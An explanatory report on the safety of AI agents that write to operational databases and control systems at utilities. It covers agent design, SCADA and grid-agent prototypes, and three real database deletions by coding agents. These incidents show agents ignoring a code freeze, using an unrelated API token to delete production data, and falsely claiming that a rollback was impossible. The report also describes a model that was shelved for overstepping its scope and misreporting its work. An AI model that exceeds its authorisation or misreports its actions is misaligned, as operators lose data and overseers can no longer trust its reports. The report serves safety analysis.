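# Predictable and safe behaviour of AI agents that write to operational databases and control systems in critical infrastructure

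## Agents, systems of record and control systems

An AI agent is software in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses and carries out actions through tools with little or no human intervention. In companies that supply power, water and transport, agents can reach both systems of record and operational technology (OT). A system of record is the database an organisation treats as the authoritative account of its assets, customers, permits or transactions. OT is the programmable equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the controllers that operate pumps, circuit breakers and railway signals.

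A write action is any agent action that changes a record, a setting or the state of equipment. Most of the safety concerns about agents in infrastructure come from write actions, which can send a crew to the wrong pump or start a pump while a crew is working on it. An agent that only reads data can still mislead the people who rely on its answers.

### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent only produces text. An ordinary program around it turns some of that text into actions. Someone gives the agent a goal, and the program passes it to the model with a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which contains the name of a function and its input values. The program runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

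In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) write one turn of the loop as zᵢ = Tₖ(hᵢ), where hᵢ is the state of the task so far (the request, the network data, earlier results), Tₖ is the tool the model picked, and zᵢ is the tool's output. The formula is the same for a tool that looks something up and a tool that changes something.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) includes a logged run that shows the loop in practice. GridMind is an early prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that runs studies of electricity grids. The user typed "solve 118", meaning a standard test network with 118 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and loads meet. The model called a tool named solve_acopf_case. A conventional solver then took 3.4 seconds to find the cheapest generator schedule that respects the physics and the equipment limits,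 a calculation called AC optimal power flow. The model took another 26 seconds to summarise the output.

The summary listed 4,242 megawatts of load and 3,868 megawatts of generation, a gap of about 374 megawatts in a calculation where the two must balance. Jin and colleagues describe a check that should catch any imbalance above a tiny fraction of the network's reference power. The agent mentioned the gap and suggested a reporting mismatch as the likely cause, but still rated the convergence "Good". It may well have been right about the cause. In a study tool, a discrepancy like this takes up a few minutes of an engineer's time.

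GridMind's get_network_status function reads data, while modify_bus_load changes the load at one bus in a simulated network held in the computer's memory, then solves the network again. If a tool with the same name and inputs were connected to real equipment, it would perform a write action on the grid, but the model's text would look identical.

Some cases are close to the boundary between reading and writing. Creating a draft work order that waits for a supervisor is still a write, though a mild one, because it changes a record. A function that fetches an alarm and marks it as acknowledged in the same step is also a write, even if its name suggests a read. Producing a report that a person reads before acting is not a write by the agent. If another program acts on the same report automatically, however, there is little practical difference between producing the report and making a write.

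An agent's credentials determine what it can change more than its instructions do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies in four other countries, lists execution privileges among an agent's parts, along with goals, triggers (the conditions on which the agent acts), a model and tools. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the whole file system. When someone asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. An agent's scope of authority is the set of records, devices and operations that its credentials technically allow it to change.

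### Records and transactions

Before a fitter at a water company opens pump 2 to replace a seal, for example, the company has to be sure that the pump is off and will stay off. When it issues the work permit, it therefore makes several changes together in its permit database: it adds a permit with the fitter's name and hours, changes the status of pump 2 from "available" to "isolated", records the numbers of the padlocks on the pump's switch, and places a hold on other jobs that need the pump.

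A database transaction is a set of changes that either all take effect, in which case the transaction commits, or are all discarded, in which case it rolls back. Without that guarantee, a crash halfway through could leave a valid permit for a pump that the control room still sees as available. The database also rejects changes that break its rules, such as a permit for a pump number that does not exist. It keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other's half-finished work, and it preserves committed changes through a power cut.

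Database transactions and constraints don't ensure that a record is true. If an agent enters pump 3 instead of pump 2, and pump 3 exists, the database commits the change without error and the system of record now names the wrong pump. A transaction also doesn't usually cover the agent's whole task. An agent that issues a permit, orders a part and reschedules a crew may make three tool calls, each of which commits separately. If the run stops after the second call, the first two changes remain in place.

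### One measurement and one command

Suppose one of the same company's control systems runs a pumping station that lifts drinking water into a reservoir 5 metres deep. A pressure sensor at the bottom reports the depth as an electric current, 4 milliamps for empty and 20 for full, so a reading of 8 milliamps means (8 − 4) / 16 × 5 = 1.25 metres. The current goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. The program starts the pump when the depth falls below 1.5 metres and stops it at 4.5. At 1.25 metres, the PLC therefore starts the pump without any action by office staff.

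The reading also goes to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which gathers values from the equipment, shows them on operators' screens and raises alarms. A historian (a database of time-stamped values) stores the reading for later analysis.

A command travels in the opposite direction, from the operator to the equipment. An operator who expects a hot afternoon raises the starting level from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, and the SCADA system writes the new number into the PLC's memory. On its next cycle, the PLC compares the number with the current depth, checks its programmed conditions (inlet valve open, enough pressure on the suction side), and closes the switch that feeds the motor. A flow meter shows whether water is moving. If an agent had the operator's access, it could set off this whole sequence with one tool call containing one number. Nothing would check that number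 before it reached the PLC unless the system had a runtime gate, a component outside the agent that checks its commands.

The safety instrumented system is separate from these systems. It has its own sensor, its own logic and its own means of cutting the power, and it brings the equipment to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. If the pressure in the outgoing main rises above what the pipe can withstand, it stops the pump regardless of any command from the PLC or the operator. A small station may have only a hard-wired pressure switch for this. The safety system's purpose is functional safety, meaning freedom from unacceptable physical harm so far as that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It protects against a bad command from an agent only as long as the agent cannot also write to the safety system.

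The pump's motor draws power from an electricity grid, which has its own control systems. The grid operator's SCADA system measures the load at the substation, and an energy management system combines thousands of such measurements into an estimate of the state of the whole network. The energy management system also calculates how power divides among the lines and tests what would happen if any single line or generator failed, a test called N-1 contingency analysis. Operators use the results when they set generator output and switch lines. GridMind and the other research agents described below do calculations of this kind.

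### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort these components with the Purdue model, a hierarchy of levels from 0, the equipment itself, to 5, the corporate network. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies also use the model to sort AI applications in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). The third column below shows where the parts of the pumping station fit in the model.

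| Level | What belongs there | In the water company | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Depth sensor, pump | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The station's PLC | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | Alarms and setpoints | Early signs of equipment faults |
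| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Stored readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business | Corporate IT | Permit database | Agents and language models in business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

According to CISA and its partners, predictive machine-learning models, which turn readings into a forecast or a label, typically fit at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically fit at levels 4 and 5, "potentially on data exported from the OT network". The table lists both established and potential uses, so it shows where each technique fits but not how widely it is installed.

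The levels also describe networks, and a change at one level can have consequences at another. A permit database belongs at level 4, several layers away from any motor, but a fitter who trusts the permit puts his hands into a level 0 device. An agent with no connection to operational technology could therefore contribute to an injury by changing the permit record.

### What agents do in infrastructure now

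*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, identifies five agents built specifically for electricity grids as of June 2026. All five had results on small test networks, the largest with 300 buses, and only one came with both code and data. The count is a minimum, since it omits X-GridAgent, which appeared in December 2025, and Tsybina and colleagues warn that new products arrive too fast for a complete review.

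Most of these prototypes run studies. Jin and colleagues tested GridMind with six language models, and all six solved the 118-bus case every time. When asked for the five most critical lines in that network, five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list and a worst overload of 165%. The study compared the models only with each other and had no reference answer to show which was right.

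*X-GridAgent* (Wen and Chen, 2025) has a wider set of tools and splits the work into three layers: one turns a request in plain language into a sequence of tasks, one passes results from task to task, and one picks tools and checks whether each task is complete. For example, a request to find the three most heavily loaded lines and test what happens if they fail becomes a power-flow run, a lookup and a contingency analysis. Eight tool servers do the computing. One of them, the Edit server, can change loads and voltage limits and add or remove lines, again in a model of a grid. According to *AgentiGrid* (2026), X-GridAgent handles a simplified form of optimal power flow on networks of up to 2,000 buses.

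Grid-Agent (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to controlling a power network. Its task is to fix out-of-range voltages, overloaded lines and disconnected buses. A planning agent proposes a set of actions, with switching first, batteries second and cuts to customers' supply last. Another agent applies the plan to a sandboxed copy of the network. A third recalculates the power flows, and if the plan hasn't helped, the software restores the earlier state. Grid-Agent cleared every scenario with four of the six language models, but only 63% and 44% of scenarios with the two smallest.

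Those results are for networks of 69 buses or fewer. One of the permitted actions is to add a battery at a chosen bus, which is instant in a simulation but requires construction on a real grid. Zhang and colleagues call the system an exploration rather than a production-ready solution, and that is the fair way to read the 100% scores.

Tsybina and colleagues built a generic agent on the design that the published systems share and ran it 480 times, with two language models, six levels of task difficulty, four grid sizes and ten attempts at each combination. It solved only the two easiest levels, and only on grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. With an OpenAI model, it got all ten attempts right on both levels. With a DeepSeek model, it failed half its attempts at the easiest level because it left out part of the load. Each time, it detected the omission and reran the calculation, but a cache treated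 the new request as a repeat of the old one and returned the old numbers.

Language models have improved since, but a better model would not have fixed that cache. The software around the model also stopped the agent on larger grids, because the code was too slow and the description of the network exceeded the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A later version of the software handles the two easiest levels on 10,000 buses, but the results are not yet available. Other groups are working on the same weaknesses. *PowerDAG* (Badmus and Pandey, 2026), which compares six agent systems over 9,000 runs, singles out as a weakness that agents cannot check a proposed action against the state of their environment before carrying it out. Rojas and colleagues let an agent report a number only if it comes from a trusted solver and passes an explicit check. Their agent for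 repairing failed contingency cases fixed 17 of 39.

Advisory tools, which leave decisions to a person, are nearer to daily use. *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (Huang, Kapoor and Louise, 2026) describes a commercial product for the kind of studies a grid company needs before it connects a new plant or data centre. Established solvers supply every number, and "engineers make the decisions". The paper reports that the product beat every rival on 519 tasks, in a comparison designed and run by the company behind the product. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are using the laboratory's operations centre to test tools that assist grid operators, and a researcher there says the aim is to augment human oversight.

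*Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026), an article on planning new grid connections, reports that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning. According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Department of Energy is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Neither project is evidence that an agent is switching grid equipment.

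Public evidence is missing for agents that execute actions on live equipment. ASD's ACSC and its partners open their guidance by stating that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but they identify no operator or task in that statement. They then advise keeping agents to low-risk work. Tsybina and colleagues found few studies that report the deployment of an actual agent. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* lists predictive maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and decision support among the uses of AI in sectors such as energy and water. It also describes "limited visibility" of where and how operators deploy the technology.

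So operators may not be giving language-model agents control of live equipment, or some may be doing so without publishing it. Either way, a utility has security reasons to keep quiet about its control room. Regulators can ask questions that researchers cannot, and New York has audited its utilities' use of AI. The headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* cites a risk in "growing dependency".

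## How erroneous actions arise and spread

An erroneous action is a write action that the responsible people would have rejected had they known the facts, whether or not it causes harm. If an agent opens a drain valve that nobody wanted open, the action is erroneous even if the tank is empty. An approved action can also be erroneous, because the supervisor who approved it may have lacked a fact that would have changed the decision.

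If an agent tells an operator that a pump is off when it is running, the false statement does not itself change any record or equipment, and any damage depends on what the operator does next. An attack can produce the same write as an error, but a person who wants the harm chooses the time and the target.

A correct response to false data is harder to distinguish from an error. Suppose the depth sensor in the pumping station sticks at 1.25 metres while the reservoir is full, and an agent starts the pump. The agent responded correctly to the reading, but anyone who knew the true depth would have rejected the start, so the write still meets the definition of an erroneous action. Because the mistake originated in the sensor, testing the agent would not reveal it.

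Public records are detailed enough to reconstruct three deletions of company databases by AI agents. All three happened at software businesses, not infrastructure operators. In these accounts, an agent's "mistaken belief" means the false assumption under which its action would have made sense. This assumption is inferred from the commands and the circumstances, and the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

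### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software by describing it. According to Fortune's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent ran commands against the live database anyway and wiped the data of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

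The freeze did not stop the agent, because nothing blocked its commands. The agent was working in development, where programmers build and test software, but it also had access to the live production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible". The company then introduced automatic separation between development and production databases and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

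The agent's mistaken belief is the least certain part of the account. In later messages it mentioned queries that came back empty, which would be consistent with it treating the database as already blank, but Fortune reports no log that confirms this. The estimate that the damage took "seconds" also comes from the agent's own text, and no recovery time has been published. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data himself. If he had accepted that false statement and given up, it could have done more lasting damage than the deletion.

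### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was moving another project's website to Amazon Web Services (AWS) using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He published a detailed timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, and the press reported the story in March.

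The deletion went through Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, and the command "terraform destroy" removes everything on that list. The state file is therefore a small system of record, and Terraform cannot check whether it is using the right one.

The events ran as follows:

1. Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent had advised him to keep them separate.
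2. At about 10 p.m. he began the deployment from a new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using Amazon's command-line tool. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison.
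4. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would use "terraform destroy" instead, because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it run.

By about 11 p.m. the course platform's database, network and servers were gone, along with two and a half years of homework and projects. The agent mistakenly believed that the state file listed only the duplicates, which was probably true before step 4. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop", but the missing file only produced some unwanted duplicates, and the danger arose when the file turned up.

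The agent used Grigorev's access to production, and the command ran with automatic approval. Nobody read the list of resources before Terraform deleted them. The database, which had one table of 1,943,200 rows, had no deletion protection, and the deletion also removed its automatic snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

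Grigorev wrote that the incident was "my fault" because he had delegated commands that he should have checked. He knows Terraform well enough to cover it in his own courses, according to Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which describes "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions". That description is fair, and it is also why the destroy command was still erroneous even though he approved it at step 5. He would have stopped it if he had known which state file was in place.

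### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion of its production data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software, when it found a credential that did not match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS.

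The agent searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task and sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which held the production database. According to Crane, this took 9 seconds.

Deleting the volume would have made sense if it had belonged only to staging. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he did not know it could also delete volumes. He blames Railway for this, saying that every Railway token has unlimited access. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the steps for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Crane and Abdelwahab agree that this token gave access to the whole account.

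Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to cancel the deletion of a volume, but its API lacked this safeguard and deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane also accepted some of the blame, saying, "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, 2026).

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April. Crane writes in his post that 23 April was "the day before our incident" and that the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon. The AI Incident Database and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also give 24 April, but the entry in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) carries the date 27 April.

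They also disagree about the data. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and his post says the reservations made since then were gone. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the recent data. The OECD entry, whose summary is labelled "AI generated", lists "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. Those reports match Crane's first post, but he wrote it before the rescue, and the 30 hours are the time that had passed when he wrote it.

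Railway recovered the deleted data after about three days. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces. Abdelwahab, speaking for Railway, says the customer is back "with all their data", and Crane's announcement gives no reason to doubt this.

The data was later recovered in full, but when customers arrived on Saturday morning to collect their rental cars, the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

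The rescue also depended on the kind of deletion. Another customer, who had deleted data inside a database, asked for the same help on Railway's forum in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied that the cases were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, and the host keeps its own snapshot for such deletions.

### What the agents wrote afterwards

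The Replit and PocketOS agents both wrote apologies that the press quoted widely. The Replit agent wrote about panicking and about "a catastrophic failure on my part". The PocketOS agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. Crane treats this text as a confession, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

An agent's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of the cause. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the language model generates a plausible answer from the session history and the question, rather than looking up a stored reason. In the PocketOS case, the input included the agent's deletion request, the project's safety rules and a question from a user who had just lost his database. Given that input, the model was likely to produce an apology citing those rules, whatever had led to the deletion request. Live Science makes a similar point,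 and adds that studies have found agents producing text that appeases the user.

Only some parts of such an explanation can be checked. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before the deletion, which could be checked against a log of its tool calls. Logs cannot confirm that it "guessed" or that the Replit agent "panicked". Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the Replit agent's account of the deletion and found that it was wrong.

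Text that an agent writes before an action is somewhat better evidence of why it acted than an explanation it writes afterwards. When Claude Code wrote that Terraform would be the cleaner way to remove the duplicates, that sentence became part of the input from which the model generated its next command. The sentence could therefore have influenced the command, though it may not have been the whole cause.

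### Common causes

In the two incidents from 2026, the agents ran reasonable commands on the wrong targets. Developers routinely delete staging volumes and duplicate servers. The information the agents had made the mistake easy, because a volume's identifier is a string of letters and digits that doesn't show whether customers depend on the volume. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, describes a similar case in which a request to change one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a configuration file pointed to the production database.

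Both agents had also just hit an obstacle. When a tool call fails, the model often proposes another route to the goal, whereas conventional software usually stops with an error message. The PocketOS agent switched from a mismatched credential to a token in an unrelated file. Claude Code switched from a command-line tool that could not finish the job to one that could delete everything. Engineers normally expect only attackers to get around safeguards, but an agent looking for another route can do so by accident.

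Tools designed for human users can make this worse. Prisma points out that its warnings name the option that overrides them, such as "--force". A person may stop and think after reading such a message, but it gives an agent a working instruction for the next step. Prisma has a commercial interest in the subject, though here it is criticising its own product.

The agents could make these deletions only because they had access to credentials that reached production. Written rules did not prevent the deletions. Lemkin's project was under a freeze, and Crane had put explicit safety rules in his project's configuration. Grigorev had a better safeguard because he was watching the agent work, but he judged its explanation rather than the list of things it was about to delete.

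Three incidents cannot show how often agents make such mistakes. They are public because they went badly and the people involved chose to write about them. Nobody has published a count of the sessions in which an agent with similar access worked correctly, or of the smaller errors that people fixed without publicising them.

### Whether better models solve the problem

Crane was using what he considered the best model on sale, and he anticipated the objection that he should have used a better one. Models have improved since April 2026, but the evidence on whether they stay within their instructions is mixed.

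In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some internal tests, it continued a task without asking for permission. It also misreported its actions more than its predecessor did. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

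The same model had improved in another respect. It was less prone to stopping before a task is complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. The PocketOS agent also pushed through an obstacle. A model that gives up less easily is usually more useful, but it is more dangerous when the obstacle is a safeguard.

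OpenAI's decision to hold back the model despite a commercial reason to release it is good evidence that the problem persists in recent models. It is poor evidence of how often the problem occurs, because the published accounts give no rates and the tests did not involve a utility's systems. The decision also shows that a developer's tests can catch this behaviour before release.

OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model released in October, is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what it could not do, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). On OpenAI's internal set of prompts designed to cause errors, GPT-6.1 Terra's error rate was 16.7% at the lowest reasoning effort, down from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At the highest effort, it still made errors on 4.3% of the prompts, or about one in 23.

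OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November after shelving the previous version (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one. The results were similar on most tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend), but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. If a company lets such an agent change its records, a supervisor could read "task complete" without learning that the agent could not confirm which line the crew meant.

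### From software companies to infrastructure

Utilities also keep records in databases, rent cloud storage and give programs access tokens. An agent at a water company could delete the wrong volume in the same way, and the company would lose permit records rather than car reservations. The same combination of a wrong target, broad credentials and an operation that takes effect at once can occur in any industry.

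The agents in all three incidents were coding agents with broad freedom to run commands on a developer's systems, whereas an agent that can only call five functions in a maintenance database has fewer ways to go wrong. Pumps and circuit breakers also have local interlocks and protection systems that a cloud database lacks, so we cannot conclude from these incidents that an agent would get a dangerous command past them. All three companies recovered their data, but a fitter injured by a wrong command could be permanently disabled.

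A false entry in a record may do more harm than a deletion because it is harder to notice. Grigorev knew something was wrong as soon as he found the course platform down. Similarly, if a permit database disappears, the permit office has to stop issuing permits, and work waits. With a single false entry, the database keeps running normally and the work goes ahead.

### A false entry in a permit database

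Suppose an electricity company uses an agent to read messages from field crews and update its permit database. At 8:40 a crew reports that line 14 is "ready to switch off, waiting for control room". The agent mistakes this planned step for a completed one and changes the line's status to "de-energised", meaning disconnected from every source of supply. The control room then postpones the switching until the next day because demand is high, so line 14 stays live.

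The database accepts the agent's entry, since "de-energised" is a valid status and line 14 exists. At 8:45 a scheduling program reads that the line is out of service and brings forward an insulator replacement and tree cutting, both of which need the line off. At 9:10 a permit officer, whose procedure allows him to rely on the database, checks the status and issues both permits. The crews set out at 9:30. Everyone and everything involved except the agent has acted correctly, given the false record.

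The error also becomes more convincing as it spreads. The officer sees a line with the status "de-energised" and two jobs booked on it. All of this comes from one row, though it looks like three pieces of evidence. Three checks that read the same row will all miss a mistake in it, whereas three independent checks that each caught nine errors in ten would let through only one error in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

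The permit lists line 14 as off, but the control-room screen shows 240 amps flowing through it, which would be impossible if it were off. The screen is part of the SCADA system and the permit is on the office network, so nobody sees both records together unless someone has built a way to compare them.

The crew is the last barrier. Line workers normally test a conductor for voltage and connect it to earth before they touch it. If the insulator crew does this, they will find that the line is live, and the company will lose a morning's work. The tree cutters work near the line rather than on it, so they may have only the permit to rely on, and someone could die if a metal pole touches the conductor.

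By 9:45 the permits are on the crews' phones and the jobs are in the schedule, so someone has to correct the row and also find every person and program that has already relied on it.

An agent with access to the control system could make its mistake more directly, by sending a wrong switching command. The effect depends heavily on whether the command opens or closes a circuit breaker.

| | False "de-energised" entry | Opening the wrong breaker | Closing a breaker on a line under repair |
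|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | An hour or more, until a crew starts work | Seconds | Seconds |
| Visibility | No alarm; the permit database looks normal | Alarm in the control room, calls from customers | Alarm, but the crew is already in danger |
| Likely harm | A wasted trip if the crew tests the line, possibly a death if not | Loss of supply, worse if other lines overload | Death or injury, unless padlocks or earth connections protect the crew |
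| Way back | Correct the entry and reach everyone who relied on it | Close the breaker after checks, often within minutes | None for an injury |

Opening the wrong breaker is the most conspicuous of these mistakes and often the easiest to repair. If it cuts off 2,000 homes for ten minutes, customers lose 20,000 customer-minutes of supply, and operators know about it almost at once. The damage would be harder to repair if the outage hit a hospital with a faulty backup generator, or a network already short of capacity. A false database entry leaves far more time to prevent harm, but that time helps little if nobody has a reason to check the entry.

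A false record can also lead to the most dangerous switching command, even when the agent has no access to the control system and the operator follows procedure. Suppose the agent marks a permit as finished while the crew is still working on the line. The control-room operator checks the database, finds no open permits and closes the breaker, which energises the line.

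## Predictability, and why write access demands it

Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane were all using their agents for ordinary work, and none of them expected to lose a database. Predictability is the degree to which people can tell beforehand what an agent will do and where it will fail. It is easy to confuse with determinism, consistency, reliability and functional safety. An agent can have one of these properties and lack the others, so a test that establishes one doesn't establish the rest.

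### Five properties

A system is deterministic if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. For an agent, the input is everything that reaches the model, including the date, the contents of the database and the results of earlier tool calls. Suppose a dispatcher at the water company asks a deterministic agent to book an inspection of pump 2, cancels it, and makes the same request a minute later. The time in the model's input has changed from 9:00 to 9:01, and the agent books a different crew. The agent is still deterministic, since the two inputs differed, but it isn't consistent.

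Consistency is the degree to which an agent gives the same result, by similar steps, when someone repeats the same task. Suppose an agent reads messages from crews and closes the matching work orders. It always handles "pump 7 done" correctly, but it always closes the order for pump 17 when the message is "pump 7 finished". The agent is fully consistent, but nobody could have predicted that the word "finished" would cause an error or can tell which of next week's messages will cause another.

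An agent can also be perfectly consistent and always wrong. If it converts every level to feet before writing it to a controller that expects metres, a request for 1.5 metres always becomes a setting of 4.92 metres. Its reliability at this task is zero, but it is still predictable, because an engineer who has noticed the error knows exactly what the agent will write. She can correct its numbers or keep it away from level settings.

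Reliability is the probability of correct behaviour over a stated period or number of tasks under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this definition requires a clear notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and known operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these yet. A utility can come closer to meeting these requirements by asking a narrow question, such as how often an agent sets the right permit status for the kinds of message its crews sent last year. The answer stops being valid if the crews start writing differently.

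Functional safety is a property of the whole installation, so a reliable agent does not guarantee it. An agent that issues 9,999 correct switching commands out of 10,000 is highly reliable, but the remaining command could energise a line while a crew is working on it and kill someone if no padlock, earth connection or interlock protects them. Conversely, a hard-wired pressure switch can keep a water main from bursting even if an agent gets half its pump commands wrong.

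### Why the same prompt can give different output

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a routine called a decoder uses the scores to pick one. Usually the decoder picks at random, with high-scoring tokens more likely. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token, but often the output can still vary between runs on the same input.

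The variation starts with rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 still gives 1,230. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

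Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so one customer's output can depend on how many other people are using the service. Another common explanation is that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, do many additions in parallel and combine the results as they finish. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists this kind of scheduling among the causes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects that explanation because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result to the last bit.

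The laboratory sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so responses that differ in one word can differ more as they continue. When the laboratory switched to routines that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

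This fix slows processing. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the better of two deterministic versions. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), software for serving language models has begun to adopt deterministic routines.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a small model at batch sizes of 1 and 32. The choice changed 62 times (0.19%), always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Even rare changes accumulate over a whole answer, and on a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

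They also found that the rounding differences disappeared at some text lengths. With one model, a 512-token text showed none at any batch size they tried, while a 384-token text showed them in batches of 8 and 16. A company that tested only at 512 tokens could wrongly conclude that its agent was deterministic.

When a model gives nearly equal probability to two ways of naming a birthplace, either choice is harmless. But if a crew's message leaves it unclear whether a line is off, the model could give nearly equal probability to two permit statuses, and it might record the wrong one.

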